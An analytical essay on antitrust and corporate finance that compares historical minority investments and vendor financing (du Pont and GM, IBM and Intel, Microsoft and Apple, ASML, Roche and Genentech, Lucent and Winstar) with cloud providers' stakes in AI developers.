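La Buy (1959), in *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Company*, adopted a stricter version of this plan. Witnesses had told him that full divestiture could cost du Pont's shareholders as much as $1.6 billion in income tax and reduce GM's share price by 20% to 30%. Under his decree, ordinary du Pont shareholders would vote about two-thirds of the GM shares, and nobody would vote the portion corresponding to the family's holding companies or to directors and officers. He also banned shared directors, special trade terms and any attempt by du Pont to influence who ran GM. He wrote that du Pont would be left with "the most sterile kind of an investment".

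In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961), the justices rejected this plan by four votes to three and ordered complete divestiture within ten years. Brennan, who again wrote the opinion, saw several ways for the influence to survive:

- Du Pont's shareholders would gain if GM bought from du Pont, so they would have a reason to vote for managers who did.
- GM's managers were used to the relationship, would know that much of it remained, and might go on favouring du Pont.
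- Competing suppliers might not try as hard to win GM's business.
- Du Pont could still sell the shares, and the buyer would presumably get the votes back. Its power to choose that buyer might persuade GM to favour its products.

Late in the case, du Pont offered to leave all the shares unvoted. Brennan refused this too. If the voting rights returned when du Pont sold the shares, it could still use the threat of a sale as leverage. If the rights disappeared for good, GM would have far fewer voting shares, and someone else could take control with a much smaller block.

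He also doubted that La Buy's bans would work. Enforcing them might require years of litigation, and no court order could list every form of improper influence. Grossman and Hart later made a similar point about contracts.

Frankfurter, writing for the three dissenters, objected that nothing in the record showed that du Pont could influence GM through shares without votes. La Buy could have tightened his decree if it failed, but a divestiture would be hard to reverse. Frankfurter was right that the majority relied more on what it called common sense than on evidence. But the U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled that du Pont broke the law, and after such a ruling it resolved doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

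The final judgment stayed in force for decades, until the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Terminating Final Judgment* (1990) ended it at du Pont's request, with the government's consent.

### What this means for suppliers without votes

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes in Anthropic, but the 1957 ruling suggests that this alone would not qualify them for the exemption, which is still in the law. The exemption also depends on why a company bought the shares, and a cloud provider that invests partly to win a customer for its computing is not buying solely for investment. One provider in the FTC's study put the cloud commitment first among its reasons for investing, which is similar to Raskob's reasoning in 1917.

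Failing to qualify for the exemption doesn't make a stake illegal, since the government would still have to show probable harm to competition. The 1961 ruling also didn't ban non-voting stakes. The Court was choosing a remedy for a company that had already broken the law, after forty years of close ties, and it might have taken a different view of a stake that had never carried votes. Its concern about selling the shares would apply to the AI deals only if a buyer could convert non-voting shares into voting ones.

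Brennan's approach to timing matters more for AI because AI developers grow quickly. A stake in a small developer might threaten nobody in its first year, but a few years later it might threaten a large share of the market. Unlike du Pont, some of the cloud companies also sell products that compete with those of the companies they partly own, in this case AI models, so the part of Section 7 about competition between the two companies could apply as well.

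The comparison is weak in other ways. Du Pont had ordinary voting shares and seats on GM's board, but La Buy found no agreement that required GM to buy anything from it. Anthropic's cloud investors have no ordinary votes, but they have contracts that commit Anthropic to very large purchases. Raskob's report, however, described an understanding with Durant about who would choose GM's directors and run its finances, so du Pont had negotiated for influence as well as buying shares.

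GM also depended far less on du Pont's products than Anthropic does on computing. Over 400 other companies sold finishes to GM in 1947, and its divisions could change suppliers, as Cadillac and Oldsmobile did. GM's purchases from du Pont that year came to $26.6 million, or 0.7% of its own sales. Anthropic spent more than half its revenue on computing and infrastructure in early 2026, and it has far fewer suppliers to choose from. Du Pont had little hold over GM apart from its shares and the people it placed there, so losing the shares removed most of its influence. A cloud provider that sold all its shares in a developer could still have influence, because it would own chips the developer needs.

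Congress amended Section 7 in 1950 to make clear that it covers deals between suppliers and customers, so Burton's main legal objection would fail today. Since the late 1970s, companies have had to notify the US authorities of many large acquisitions in advance, which makes a challenge thirty years later less likely, though still possible. Judges now tend to expect more economic evidence of harm from supplier deals than Brennan required, so the government would probably have to answer Burton's evidence about paint if it brought the du Pont case today.

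## IBM, Microsoft and the chipmakers: minority stakes between technology companies

In December 1982 IBM, then the dominant computer maker, bought 12% of the chipmaker Intel. Intel was one of IBM's suppliers, whereas Du Pont had invested in a customer. IBM promised from the start to keep its stake below a third.

### IBM and Intel

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981 with an Intel microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Greenwald (1983), in *The Colossus That Works*, put sales at about 200,000 machines in 1982 and expected at least 800,000 in 1983. Intel had a poor 1982. It hired staff and opened two new facilities because orders rose early in the year, but the recovery didn't last. In its annual report, Intel reported revenue of $899.8 million and net income of $30 million, far below the level of a few years earlier.

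IBM paid Intel $250 million, or $40 a share, for newly issued stock. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *IBM buys big stake in chipmaker*, Intel planned to spend the money on research and production capacity. An IBM spokesman said the company wanted "a strong merchant semiconductor industry", meaning chipmakers that sell to others. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chairman, thought IBM was also preparing to compete with Japan. The investment equalled 28% of Intel's 1982 revenue and less than 1% of IBM's.

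IBM said it would never own more than 30% of Intel and would keep buying chips from other manufacturers. It had good reason to be careful, because the US government had dropped a 13-year antitrust case against it only that January. The 30% limit may also have reassured Intel's other customers, many of which competed with IBM. IBM got the right to a seat on Intel's board and later raised its stake to 20%.

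A licence protected IBM better than its shares in Intel did. Large computer makers disliked depending on one factory, so they usually insisted on a second source, another manufacturer that could make the same chip. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision* (2008), four former Intel executives recall that pressure from IBM led Intel to license its processors to a competitor, AMD, in 1982. A year later, IBM obtained the right to make Intel's microprocessors for its own computers. In return, it promised to buy a certain share of the chips it needed from Intel, as long as Intel could deliver them. If Intel raised its prices, IBM could threaten to make more of the chips itself, which a 12% stake would not have allowed.

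IBM also had influence over Intel as a customer before it owned shares. Jack Carsten, one of the four executives, remembered that around 1978 IBM began secretly buying Intel's memory units because it couldn't make enough of its own. In one year it bought more than $40 million worth, when Intel's total sales were only a couple of hundred million dollars. Intel's accountants eventually insisted on disclosing the purchases, and many other companies then placed orders.

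In October 1985 Intel introduced the 386, a much more powerful processor. Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, urged IBM several times to use it, but IBM preferred to design its own faster version of the previous chip under its licence, a project that later failed. Intel worked instead with Compaq, which made IBM-compatible computers, and IBM's stake didn't prevent this. House thought the licence had made matters worse for IBM, because its purchasing staff paid little attention to the 386 while they expected to have a chip of their own. This account relies on the memories of people on Intel's side, more than twenty years later.

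IBM began to withdraw in February 1986, when it issued bonds that holders could exchange for Intel shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM is waiving its right to a seat on Intel's board* (1986), IBM did so for technical reasons connected with the bonds. In June 1987 Intel bought back 8.9 million shares from IBM for $361.6 million. IBM then sold another 5.9 million to outside investors for about $309 million and kept 7.8 million for the bondholders. The two sales brought in about $671 million, more than the $642.7 million IBM had paid for its entire 20%.

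IBM explained the sale differently from Intel's former executives. In the Los Angeles Times article *IBM Sells $300 Million of Intel Shares, Ending Stake in Supplier*, an IBM spokeswoman called it an investment decision and said the company had achieved its aim of strengthening a major chipmaker. Carsten remembered that IBM was very angry with Intel and cancelled several technology contracts in the same period. Intel's share price had almost tripled from its low of the previous twelve months, so IBM had a reason to sell whichever account is right. But if IBM's managers had believed the shares gave them a say over Intel's products, a quarrel about products would have been a reason to keep the shares.

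IBM and Intel continued to do business after IBM gave up its stake. At the time of the buyback, Tech Monitor reported that IBM had been Intel's largest customer in the previous year and would keep buying substantial amounts from it until at least 1990. It also reported that IBM could still make the 286 and 386 under licence. Tom Dunlap, Intel's former general counsel, recalled that the two companies had agreed to end the licence. Given Tech Monitor's report, they may have done so later than his account implies.

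### Microsoft and Apple

When Microsoft invested in Apple in 1997, Apple's Macintosh competed with computers that ran Microsoft's Windows, but many Macintosh owners also used Microsoft's Office programs. Apple (1997) reported revenue of $1.6 billion for the quarter to March, down from $2.2 billion a year earlier. On 6 August, Steve Jobs announced that Microsoft would invest $150 million in the company.

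Microsoft's shares in Apple were preferred shares, which ordinarily rank ahead of common shares if a company fails. The contract (FindLaw, *Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement*) made them non-voting but convertible into common stock. According to Mother Jones' *Apple Computer, Inc* (1998), they would become voting stock in August 2000. Microsoft therefore had no vote for three years. Lichtenberg compares this arrangement to the non-voting stock that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

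The companies agreed on several other things at the same time:

- Microsoft would keep making Office for the Macintosh for five years.
- Apple would make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default web browser on its computers.
- Each company would license its patents to the other, and Apple would drop a long-running copyright lawsuit.
- They would work together to make their versions of the programming language Java compatible.

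The $150 million was probably the least important part of Microsoft's deal with Apple. It equalled about 9% of Apple's revenue for one quarter and less than half of a $375 million research write-off Apple took that quarter. But buying shares let Microsoft show customers and software companies that it expected Apple to survive, which may have helped Apple more than the cash.

Microsoft's promise about Office was probably worth the most to Apple. Without it, Apple would have struggled to sell computers to businesses that kept their documents in Word and Excel. Microsoft could threaten to stop making Office for the Mac because it owned the software, whether or not it held Apple shares. The trial judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found in 1999 that the company had used this threat to make Apple favour Internet Explorer.

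Microsoft gained most from the agreement's browser and patent terms. Its browser was competing with Netscape's, which was then widely used, and most people keep the browser that comes with their computer. Macintosh owners could still choose another one, as AppleInsider points out, so the agreement gave Microsoft an advantage but not exclusivity.

Apple and Microsoft seem to have first met to settle their patent dispute and then widened the talks, according to Neowin's *A quick look back at when Microsoft invested $150 million in Apple* (2023). In the contract's opening clauses, reproduced by FindLaw, Apple sells the shares "in connection with" the patent licence and the technology agreement. Some of the $150 million may therefore have been payment for a settlement, although Microsoft received valuable shares in return.

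The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 6th* suggests another motive for Microsoft's investment in Apple, which was to deflect antitrust criticism. This is plausible, since Apple's failure would have left Windows with even less competition. Taking non-voting shares also made the investment look less like a takeover.

Microsoft started converting its shares as soon as it could. An Apple filing on Docoh shows that about half of the 150,000 preferred shares remained at the end of September 2000. Only 3,300 remained by December, when Microsoft's promise to make Office had almost two years left. Judging by these figures, the full investment came to less than 6% of Apple's common stock at that time.

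### Three chipmakers and ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. In 2012 it was working on two costly projects. One would use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer patterns, and the other would handle wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, so that each could hold about twice as many chips.

In a July 2012 filing, ASML offered its customers up to 25% of its shares for €4.19 billion and asked them to commit another €1.38 billion to research between 2013 and 2017. Intel, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung together took 23% of the shares and agreed to provide all of the research money.

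| Customer | Stake | Paid for shares | Promised for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | About €830 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | About €503 million | €276 million |

The three customers paid €3.85 billion for their shares, and ASML passed all of it on to its other shareholders in what it called a synthetic buyback. According to Silicon Semiconductor, an existing shareholder with 100 shares received €918 in cash and kept 77 shares. This was equivalent to selling 23 shares at €39.91 each, the price the three customers paid. The total number of ASML shares stayed about the same, and ASML gained only the research money.

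A chipmaker that paid for ASML's research would also be helping its competitors, who could buy the same machines. Owning shares in ASML would let it recover some of its spending when those competitors placed orders and ASML's value rose. Eric Meurice, ASML's chief executive, said at the time that the investors would get no privileges over other customers, and that the shares were their compensation.

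ASML also said that the results would be available to every chipmaker without restriction. But Intel committed to advance orders for both kinds of machine, according to Evertiq (2012), and early orders can bring early delivery. The three also decided which research to support, so they may have influenced ASML's priorities even without exclusive rights to the results.

Intel paid the most but seems to have gained no lasting advantage. TSMC and Samsung were making chips in volume with EUV by 2019, several years before Intel, though Intel's own decisions explain much of its delay. The customers' money also funded work on 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted.

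ASML used a foundation to restrict its customers' votes. When ASML issued TSMC's shares, the foundation held them and gave TSMC depositary receipts, which represented the shares' financial value but carried limited voting rights (ASML, 2012). The customers could vote only in "limited extraordinary circumstances", according to *TSMC joins ASML's customer co-investment programme for innovation* by De Brauw, ASML's lawyers. The three customers, which competed with one another and all needed ASML's machines, therefore had little power to vote for managers who would favour them.

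ASML's other shareholders had to approve the buyback and everything beyond Intel's first 10%. Semiconductor Digest reported that if they had refused, Intel would still have owned just under 10% and paid for the 450-millimetre project, but TSMC and Samsung could not have joined on those terms.

All three later sold shares. TSMC sold its whole stake in 2015, and Samsung sold half of its stake in 2016 and the rest in 2023. AFM's *Intel Corporation* (2017), an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register, shows Intel holding 37.3 million of its original 63 million receipts. The register still classed the attached votes as potential.

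### Microsoft and Telewest

Three years after the Apple deal, Microsoft was trying to buy a stake in Telewest, a British cable television company, from the US cable company MediaOne for about $3 billion. Press reports of the stake's size range from 23.7% to about 30%, but those on the final settlement give 23.7%.

Microsoft made software for digital set-top boxes, which connect televisions to a cable service. A cable company usually chooses the software for its customers' boxes. The purchase would have given Microsoft joint control of Telewest with Liberty Media, a subsidiary of AT&T. Microsoft also had a stake in NTL, another large British cable company, so it could have influenced the choice of software at both.

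The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, opened a full investigation in March 2000. According to CMS's *Full investigation into the Microsoft/Liberty Media/Telewest concentration*, the Commission wanted to know how the deal would affect set-top box software and cable subscribers' choices. It sent Microsoft formal objections in May. CIOL reported that by early July officials had circulated a draft decision to block joint control.

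Microsoft gave up joint control of Telewest on 7 July. Agence Europe's *Microsoft gives up joint control of Telewest, Commission ends investigation* (2000) quotes the Commission's announcement that it would "not take any further action". Microsoft kept its 23.7% stake, but under the settlement described in Reuters' *Microsoft happy with solution on Telewest* (2000), it would cut all structural links with Liberty and surrender any rights that gave it decisive influence over Telewest's decisions.

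John Frank, a Microsoft lawyer, said the company had concluded that those management rights "were not centrally important" to its goals as an investor. But Microsoft had defended the original deal for four months and gave up the rights only when the Commission was close to blocking it. Microsoft probably valued the rights, though less than the rest of the deal.

The Commission closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft's remaining stake would harm competition, because without joint control the purchase no longer counted as a merger under EU law. The British government examined the stake. 4RFV reports that Stephen Byers, the minister responsible, accepted official advice that the competition concerns were too weak to justify a full inquiry.

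The Commission then looked at Microsoft's investments in other cable companies and found influence that did not depend on a controlling stake. According to Pinsent Masons' *Microsoft agrees to play fair in European cable TV market*, Microsoft had set up joint technology boards with NTL and the Dutch company UPC when it invested in them. These boards, which shareholdings and votes alone would not have revealed, made binding recommendations about which technology each company should use. Microsoft agreed to change these arrangements as well.

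### The four deals compared

| | IBM in Intel, 1982 | Microsoft in Apple, 1997 | Three chipmakers in ASML, 2012 | Microsoft in Telewest, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $250 million, later $642.7 million in total | $150 million | €3.85 billion for shares, €1.38 billion for research | About $3 billion |
| Relative to the recipient | First payment was 28% of 1982 revenue | About 2% of annual revenue at the early-1997 rate | Shares 23% of ASML's value at the deal price, research 8% | About 24% of Telewest's value at the deal price |
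| Percentage | 12%, later 20% | Under 6% if converted in 2000 | 15%, 5% and 3% | 23.7% |
| Votes | Ordinary shares and a right to a board seat | None for three years | Only in exceptional circumstances | Minority holding, without the rights that gave joint control |
| Commercial terms | Chip licence and a promise to buy from Intel | Office, default browser and patent licence | Research funding and advance orders from Intel | Possible customer for set-top box software |
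| Exit | Sold in 1986 and 1987, partly through bonds | Nearly all converted by December 2000 | Sold in stages from 2015 | Kept the stake when the case closed |

The size of an investment can be a misleading guide to how much it helped the recipient. Intel kept the $250 million that IBM paid for its shares, and Apple also kept the money invested in it. ASML passed its investors' money on to other shareholders. Telewest received none of Microsoft's $3 billion because Microsoft bought the shares from an existing owner.

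None of these deals is a clear case of circular spending. IBM and the chipmakers that invested in ASML were customers of the companies they invested in, so they paid their suppliers for both shares and products. Telewest might have bought Microsoft's set-top box software, but Microsoft's money had gone to MediaOne rather than to Telewest. A customer that invests in a supplier usually wants a better or more secure supply, whereas a cloud provider's investment in a developer can also return to the provider as sales.

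The recipients also had more ways to resist their investors. Intel could sell the 386 to Compaq when IBM didn't want it, and by 1987 IBM accounted for only about a tenth of Intel's sales. ASML's three investors had competing interests, and each needed its machines. Apple was in the weakest position because it had no good substitute for Office, and that would have been true even if Microsoft had never bought a share.

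## Roche and Genentech: drug companies that funded biotechnology firms

Intel and ASML already had large sales when their customers invested in them. Most young biotechnology firms, which use genes and living cells to develop medicines, have nothing to sell for years while they pay for laboratory work and then for trials on patients. Lerner and Malmendier (2008) report in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* that in the 1990s, alliances with other companies overtook public share sales as biotechnology firms' main source of money.

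In a typical alliance, a large drug company pays a small firm to research a new medicine. The small firm keeps the patents but licenses them to its partner, which handles most of the marketing and takes most of the profit. The small firm gets a percentage of sales as a royalty. The partner may also buy shares in the small firm, and it may have competing medicines.

AI developers make a similar trade when they give a cloud provider shares and resale rights in return for money they can't yet earn. The main difference is that a drug company doesn't usually sell its partner the most expensive thing the partner needs, so little of its investment comes back as sales.

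### Genentech sells a majority of its shares

Genentech, founded in 1976, was the leading biotechnology company in 1990, but its heart attack drug Activase had sold less well than investors had hoped. Its share price had fallen from more than $60 in 1987 to around $20. In February 1990 the Swiss drug company Roche agreed to invest $2.1 billion for about 60% of Genentech (Los Angeles Times, *Swiss Drug Firm Buys Majority of Genentech Stock*, 1990).

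Most of the money Roche paid went to Genentech's shareholders. Genentech's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (1995) puts the final cost at $1,537.2 million for half of the existing shares, at $36 each, and $487.3 million for new shares. Genentech itself received about a quarter of the total, but that was still more than its 1989 revenue. Roche also got an option to buy all the remaining shares by the end of June 1995.

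The two companies competed in some areas. The FTC approved the deal only after Roche agreed to sell its technology for a hormone-related product and license some of its patents on an AIDS drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Roche and Genentech Sign Consent Order Allowing Merger*.

Fritz Gerber, Roche's chairman, praised Genentech's entrepreneurial culture and said "We'd be the last ones to kill that spirit." The two companies also signed a governance agreement. As it stood in 1995, it limited Roche in several ways:

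- Roche could name only two of Genentech's thirteen directors.
- It could not own more than 75% of the votes unless it bought the whole company.
- Apart from using its option, it could not propose a merger unless the independent directors found that Genentech's business had suffered serious and lasting damage.

Under Genentech's charter, any such merger also needed approval from most of the independent directors and from the holders of most of the shares that Roche didn't own, so Roche could not force a merger through with its majority of the votes alone.

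### A new option and a larger licence

By 1995 Roche had bought more shares on the stock market and owned about 65% of Genentech. Its option let it buy the rest at $60 a share, but many analysts expected it to let the option lapse. BioWorld reported that some thought Genentech's shares could then fall to $40.

Genentech agreed to extend the option by four years. Roche could buy all the public shares at a price that started at $62.50 and rose every quarter to $82, plus 50 cents once a court approved the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit. If Roche had not bought the shares by the end of June 1999, shareholders could sell them back for $60 each, with money that Roche had to provide. The right to sell protected shareholders against a fall in the price, but Roche's option limited their gains, because nobody would pay much more than $82 for a share that Roche could buy at that price.

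Roche also received an exclusive licence to sell certain Genentech products outside the United States. For ten years it could add more products, one at a time. It would pay half of most development costs for the products it chose, and royalties of 12.5% to 20% of sales. Roche gained much more of Genentech's business without any new seats on the board.

Holders of a majority of the shares that Roche didn't own had to approve the plan. Genentech's independent directors had also reviewed it twice, because a possible conflict of interest involving the chief executive in office during the talks had come to light.

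The protections were temporary. Once the period for selling shares back ended, Roche could name directors in proportion to its stake, which would give it a majority of the board. All but two of the directors it named would have to be independent of Roche.

In June 1999 Roche used its option and became Genentech's only shareholder. It then sold part of the company back to the public in three offerings between July 1999 and March 2000, according to the Associated Press (2009), although it could have merged Genentech into its own business. Genentech again had outside shareholders, and the two companies had a new contract, the affiliation agreement.

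### The fight over the remaining 44%

In July 2008 Roche owned 55.9% of Genentech and offered $89 for each of the other shares, or about $43.7 billion in total. Genentech had split its shares several times since 1999, so this price isn't comparable with the earlier ones. The offer was only 8.8% above the latest market price, and Pink Sheet (2008) reported that many investors balked at it. Analysts quoted by BioWorld expected Roche to raise its bid only modestly, because it already had control.

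Genentech's board set up a special committee of independent directors, which rejected the offer in August. At the end of January 2009, Roche announced that it would take a lower offer of $86.50 a share directly to shareholders. Arthur Levinson, Genentech's chief executive, told employees that the company had learned of this only a few hours before the public did.

The committee urged shareholders to reject Roche's bid. According to domain-b's *Genentech tells shareholders to reject Roche bid* (2009), it expected Genentech's annual revenue to grow from $13.4 billion in 2008 to $38.8 billion in 2024. By 11 March, shareholders had offered Roche about 2.9 million shares, less than 1% of those it wanted.

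On 12 March the two sides agreed on $95 a share, or $46.8 billion in total. According to Fierce Biotech's *Roche and Genentech reach a friendly agreement to combine two organizations* (2009), the offer depended on public shareholders selling most of their shares to Roche, and any who held out would receive the same price in a later merger.

| Date | Roche's stake | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | About 60% | Roche bought existing and new shares |
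| September 1995 | About 65% | It had bought more on the stock market |
| June 1999 | 100% | It used its option |
| July 2008 | 55.9% | It had sold shares back to the public |
| March 2009 | 100%, once the deal closed | It agreed to pay $95 a share |

### Why Genentech's independence lasted, and why it ended

The governance agreement is the obvious explanation for Genentech's independence in the 1990s. A company with 65% of the votes would normally choose the whole board, but Roche had agreed to choose only two directors. Genentech's managers could therefore plan research without worrying that Roche would replace them.

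The agreement can't explain why Roche kept Genentech separate in 1999, when Roche owned every share and could have rewritten any contract between the two companies. Roche may have done so because it valued Genentech's scientists, who could leave. Its chairman in 2009, Franz Humer, gave this reason for keeping Genentech's research separate after that year's takeover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roche to take over Genentech for $47 billion*. But Roche also raised cash by selling Genentech shares in 1999, so its decision doesn't prove that it put Genentech's independence first.

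By 2008 Roche had stronger reasons to want all of Genentech. Some of Roche's own patents were expiring, and Genentech was its best hope for growth, according to *Roche Gets Genentech for US$46.8 B* (Ahmed, 2009). Trial results for Genentech's cancer drug Avastin were also due, and good results would have raised the price. Once Roche had made its bid public, it was hard to withdraw. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported that Steve Krognes, a former Roche executive, later said "there was no way back".

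The special committee's resistance brought shareholders about $3 billion more than Roche's first offer. It did not keep Genentech independent, which wasn't really the committee's job. The committee objected to the price, so it had little reason to keep resisting once Roche offered enough. Protections for minority shareholders make a takeover slower and more expensive, but they don't require anyone to refuse a good price for the sake of the research.

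Genentech kept some independence after the sale, but at Roche's discretion. Roche kept the company's research and early development as a separate centre on Genentech's California campus.

### How alliances divide control

Genentech was unusually large and successful, so studies of many smaller alliances are a better guide to what normally happens. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995, mostly between biotechnology and drug companies. They counted how many of 25 control rights each contract gave to the company providing the money. These rights, which only some contracts granted, included managing clinical trials, making the product, marketing it alone, delaying scientific publications and sitting on the research firm's board.

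They were testing a theory by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which builds on the work on incomplete contracts. Suppose a new drug would be worth $100 million if the research firm controlled the project, with $40 million going to its partner. If the partner had control, the drug would be worth only $80 million, but the partner would get $60 million. Both would be better off if the research firm kept control and paid the partner a little over $20 million. A firm with no cash can't make that payment, so the partner gets control and $20 million of value is lost.

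The results weakly fit this prediction. Research firms with more cash tended to give up fewer rights, with a correlation of −0.21, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The correlation for total assets was the same. In one set of estimates, an extra $100 million of assets was associated with the partner getting 0.8 fewer rights, but few of these firms had close to $100 million. Repligen, which Lerner and Merges describe as well above the average, had total assets of $41 million, which corresponds to about a third of one right. Their measures explained only about 6% of the variation between contracts.

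Other results fit the theory less well. Research firms tended to keep less control of early projects, although one would expect them to keep more because their own work matters most at that stage. Firms with more patents but little money also gave up more rights. Lerner and Merges questioned whether the parties designed these contracts to create the most value for both.

The contracts also show that a financing company can gain control over a project without a board seat. Among the alliances in which the financing company held shares in the research firm, only 38% gave it a board seat, but 78% let it market the product alone and 90% let it shelve the project.

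Three of their case studies show more of the bargaining:

| Research firm and partner | The firm's position | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| ALZA and Ciba-Geigy, 1978 | About $1 million in the bank, losing $2 million a month | Three of eleven board seats and 20% of the votes |
| ImmuLogic and Marion Merrell Dow, 1991 | Had sold shares to the public seven months earlier | An equal say in US marketing strategy |
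| Repligen and Eli Lilly, 1992 | $33 million in cash | Manufacturing, and much of the control over developing the main drug |

ImmuLogic sold shares to the public before it negotiated because its managers feared that a drug company would drag out the talks until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money and then demand more.

Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss drug company, had almost every form of control over ALZA. Besides its votes and directors, it could license any ALZA product and block ALZA's alliances with others. ALZA's researchers still went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions. Ciba-Geigy gave up in 1981 and sold its shares back. This is one case, but it supports the idea that Roche had practical reasons to leave Genentech's scientists alone.

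### Deals signed when money was scarce

If research firms that are short of money give up too much control, their alliances should turn out worse. In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) tested this on 200 biotechnology alliances from the same period, comparing those signed when biotechnology firms could raise little money from investors with those signed when they could raise more.

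In lean periods, contracts were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner. These alliances were significantly less successful. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances* reports that alliances from lean periods were less likely to lead to a drug that the US regulator approved. If the market later recovered, the companies were disproportionately likely to renegotiate.

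An earlier version of the study, *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), tied the failures more closely to control. It found the poor results among lean-period agreements that gave the partner most of the control. This finding matches the prediction of Aghion and Tirole's theory and makes it less likely that bad times alone were to blame.

The firms that accepted the harshest terms may have had the weakest drugs, in which case they would have failed more often under any contract. The renegotiations could mean that both sides wanted to correct an inefficient contract, or that the research firm could now find money elsewhere and used this to demand a better deal at the partner's expense.

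Scarce money also had a narrower effect than these results suggest. The amount that biotechnology firms had recently raised on the stock market made almost no difference to Lerner and Merges's count of all 25 rights. It mattered only for a group of five rights to manage the alliance, such as the rights to run trials and handle marketing.

### Later studies

Giving the larger partner some control can be sensible even when the research firm isn't desperate. Lerner and Malmendier studied 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. The executives they interviewed worried that researchers might spend a partner's money on other projects. The typical research firm had signed four other agreements in the previous three years, and its patents cited about twice as many non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, as its partner's did. Its scientists therefore had the opportunity and some reason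 to follow their own interests.

A contract that names a particular drug and the experiments to run can forbid researchers from diverting the financing company's money. If the parties don't yet know which drug they are looking for, the financing company can instead ask for the right to end the alliance at any time and take broad rights to the results. The threat of this discourages researchers from diverting the money. About 39% of the contracts let the financing company end the alliance without a specific triggering event such as bankruptcy, and 11% also gave it broad rights to the results. As the theory predicted, contracts that named no specific drug were more likely to include both rights.

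This gives a more favourable explanation for some of the control that drug companies receive. It doesn't apply directly to Genentech, because Lerner and Malmendier left out research firms whose partner held a majority stake or an option to buy them.

In *Can't Buy Me Rights!*, Häussler surveyed companies instead of reading their contracts. She identified fifteen control rights, only five of which were usually in dispute, and found that incentives as well as bargaining power affected who got them.

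Alliances may also help research firms on average. Research reported by Knowledge at Wharton found that drugs developed jointly were up to 30 percentage points more likely to get through human testing than drugs developed by one company. This is compatible with the results for lean periods, because those compared alliances only with other alliances. But drug companies may pick the best projects, so the partner's help may not explain the whole difference.

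### What could apply to AI developers

The finding that a firm short of money gives up more control is the most likely to apply to AI developers, since it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to medicine. It also suggests that developers who signed when few others would fund them probably accepted worse terms than they could get later, and should try to renegotiate once they have alternatives. Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their original terms as other investors have come in.

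ALZA's experience probably applies to AI developers too, because they also depend on researchers who can leave. A cloud provider, like a drug company, may worry that researchers will use its support for other projects. The provider has the advantage of seeing how much computing the developer uses, though not necessarily what for.

Leading AI developers, however, have a very different bargaining position from the research firms in Lerner and Malmendier's model. Lerner and Malmendier assumed that the drug company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because many research firms compete for a few sources of money. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and several cloud providers want to fund them. A leading developer's bargaining position today is closer to Genentech's in 2008 than to ALZA's in 1978.

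Drug patents make some of these arrangements possible. A patent covers a specific invention for years, so Roche could choose Genentech's products one at a time and sell them only outside the United States. AI models are harder to license separately because each new one builds on the methods, data and software behind the last. A model may also be out of date within a year, so a licence to it alone would quickly lose its value. A cloud provider therefore has reason to ask for rights to future models as well, which puts more of the developer's business under one contract.

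Clinical trials divide a drug project into stages, and the partner can pay more or leave at each one. The trials also end in a regulator's decision, which gave Lerner and his colleagues a fairly clear measure of success. AI developers have no equivalent, and there are too few of them for a comparison of 200 contracts, so nobody has been able to test whether developers that gave up more control did worse.

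## Lucent and Winstar: suppliers that lend to their customers

In vendor finance, a supplier lends a customer money to buy the supplier's own products. Most of the money comes straight back to the supplier, unlike the money that drug companies put into biotechnology firms. Carmakers routinely lend this way to buyers with steady incomes. The practice is riskier when the borrower is a new company with large debts and few customers.

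In the late 1990s, new American telephone companies needed expensive networks before they had many subscribers, and equipment makers lent them the money. Lucent Technologies was then the largest telephone equipment maker in North America. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Lucent committed $5.7 billion of credit to its customers in one year, and that its competitor Nortel had $4.1 billion committed at the end of 2000. The investor Tunguz gives a higher figure for Lucent, $8.1 billion. One of Lucent's biggest loans went to Winstar Communications.

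### How the loans became sales

Winstar sold phone and internet connections to businesses. Antennas on its customers' roofs exchanged radio signals with nearby hubs, which connected to the wider telephone network. In October 1998, Winstar signed a credit agreement and a supply agreement with Lucent.

Lucent's credit agreement with Winstar offered $2 billion, of which Winstar could borrow up to $500 million at any one time, and gave Lucent almost all of Winstar's assets as security (*Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court, D. Delaware, 2005). Winstar owed about $1.2 billion by May 2000, so the limit must have been relaxed later or have covered only part of the debt.

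Winstar could spend the loans only on its network. Its supply agreement required it to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Schubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (2009). The penalty for buying less was at most $3 million a year, a small amount for a company spending hundreds of millions. Winstar's need for more credit gave it a much stronger reason to keep buying from Lucent.

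Lucent couldn't build the whole network itself, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do much of the work. Lucent lent Winstar money, Winstar paid it to Lucent, and Lucent paid it to the subsidiary. The payments to the subsidiary totaled about $325 million between January 1999 and October 2000, and Lucent couldn't count them as revenue because it didn't control the work. Winstar wanted the arrangement because it could record the cost as part of a long-lasting asset rather than an immediate expense.

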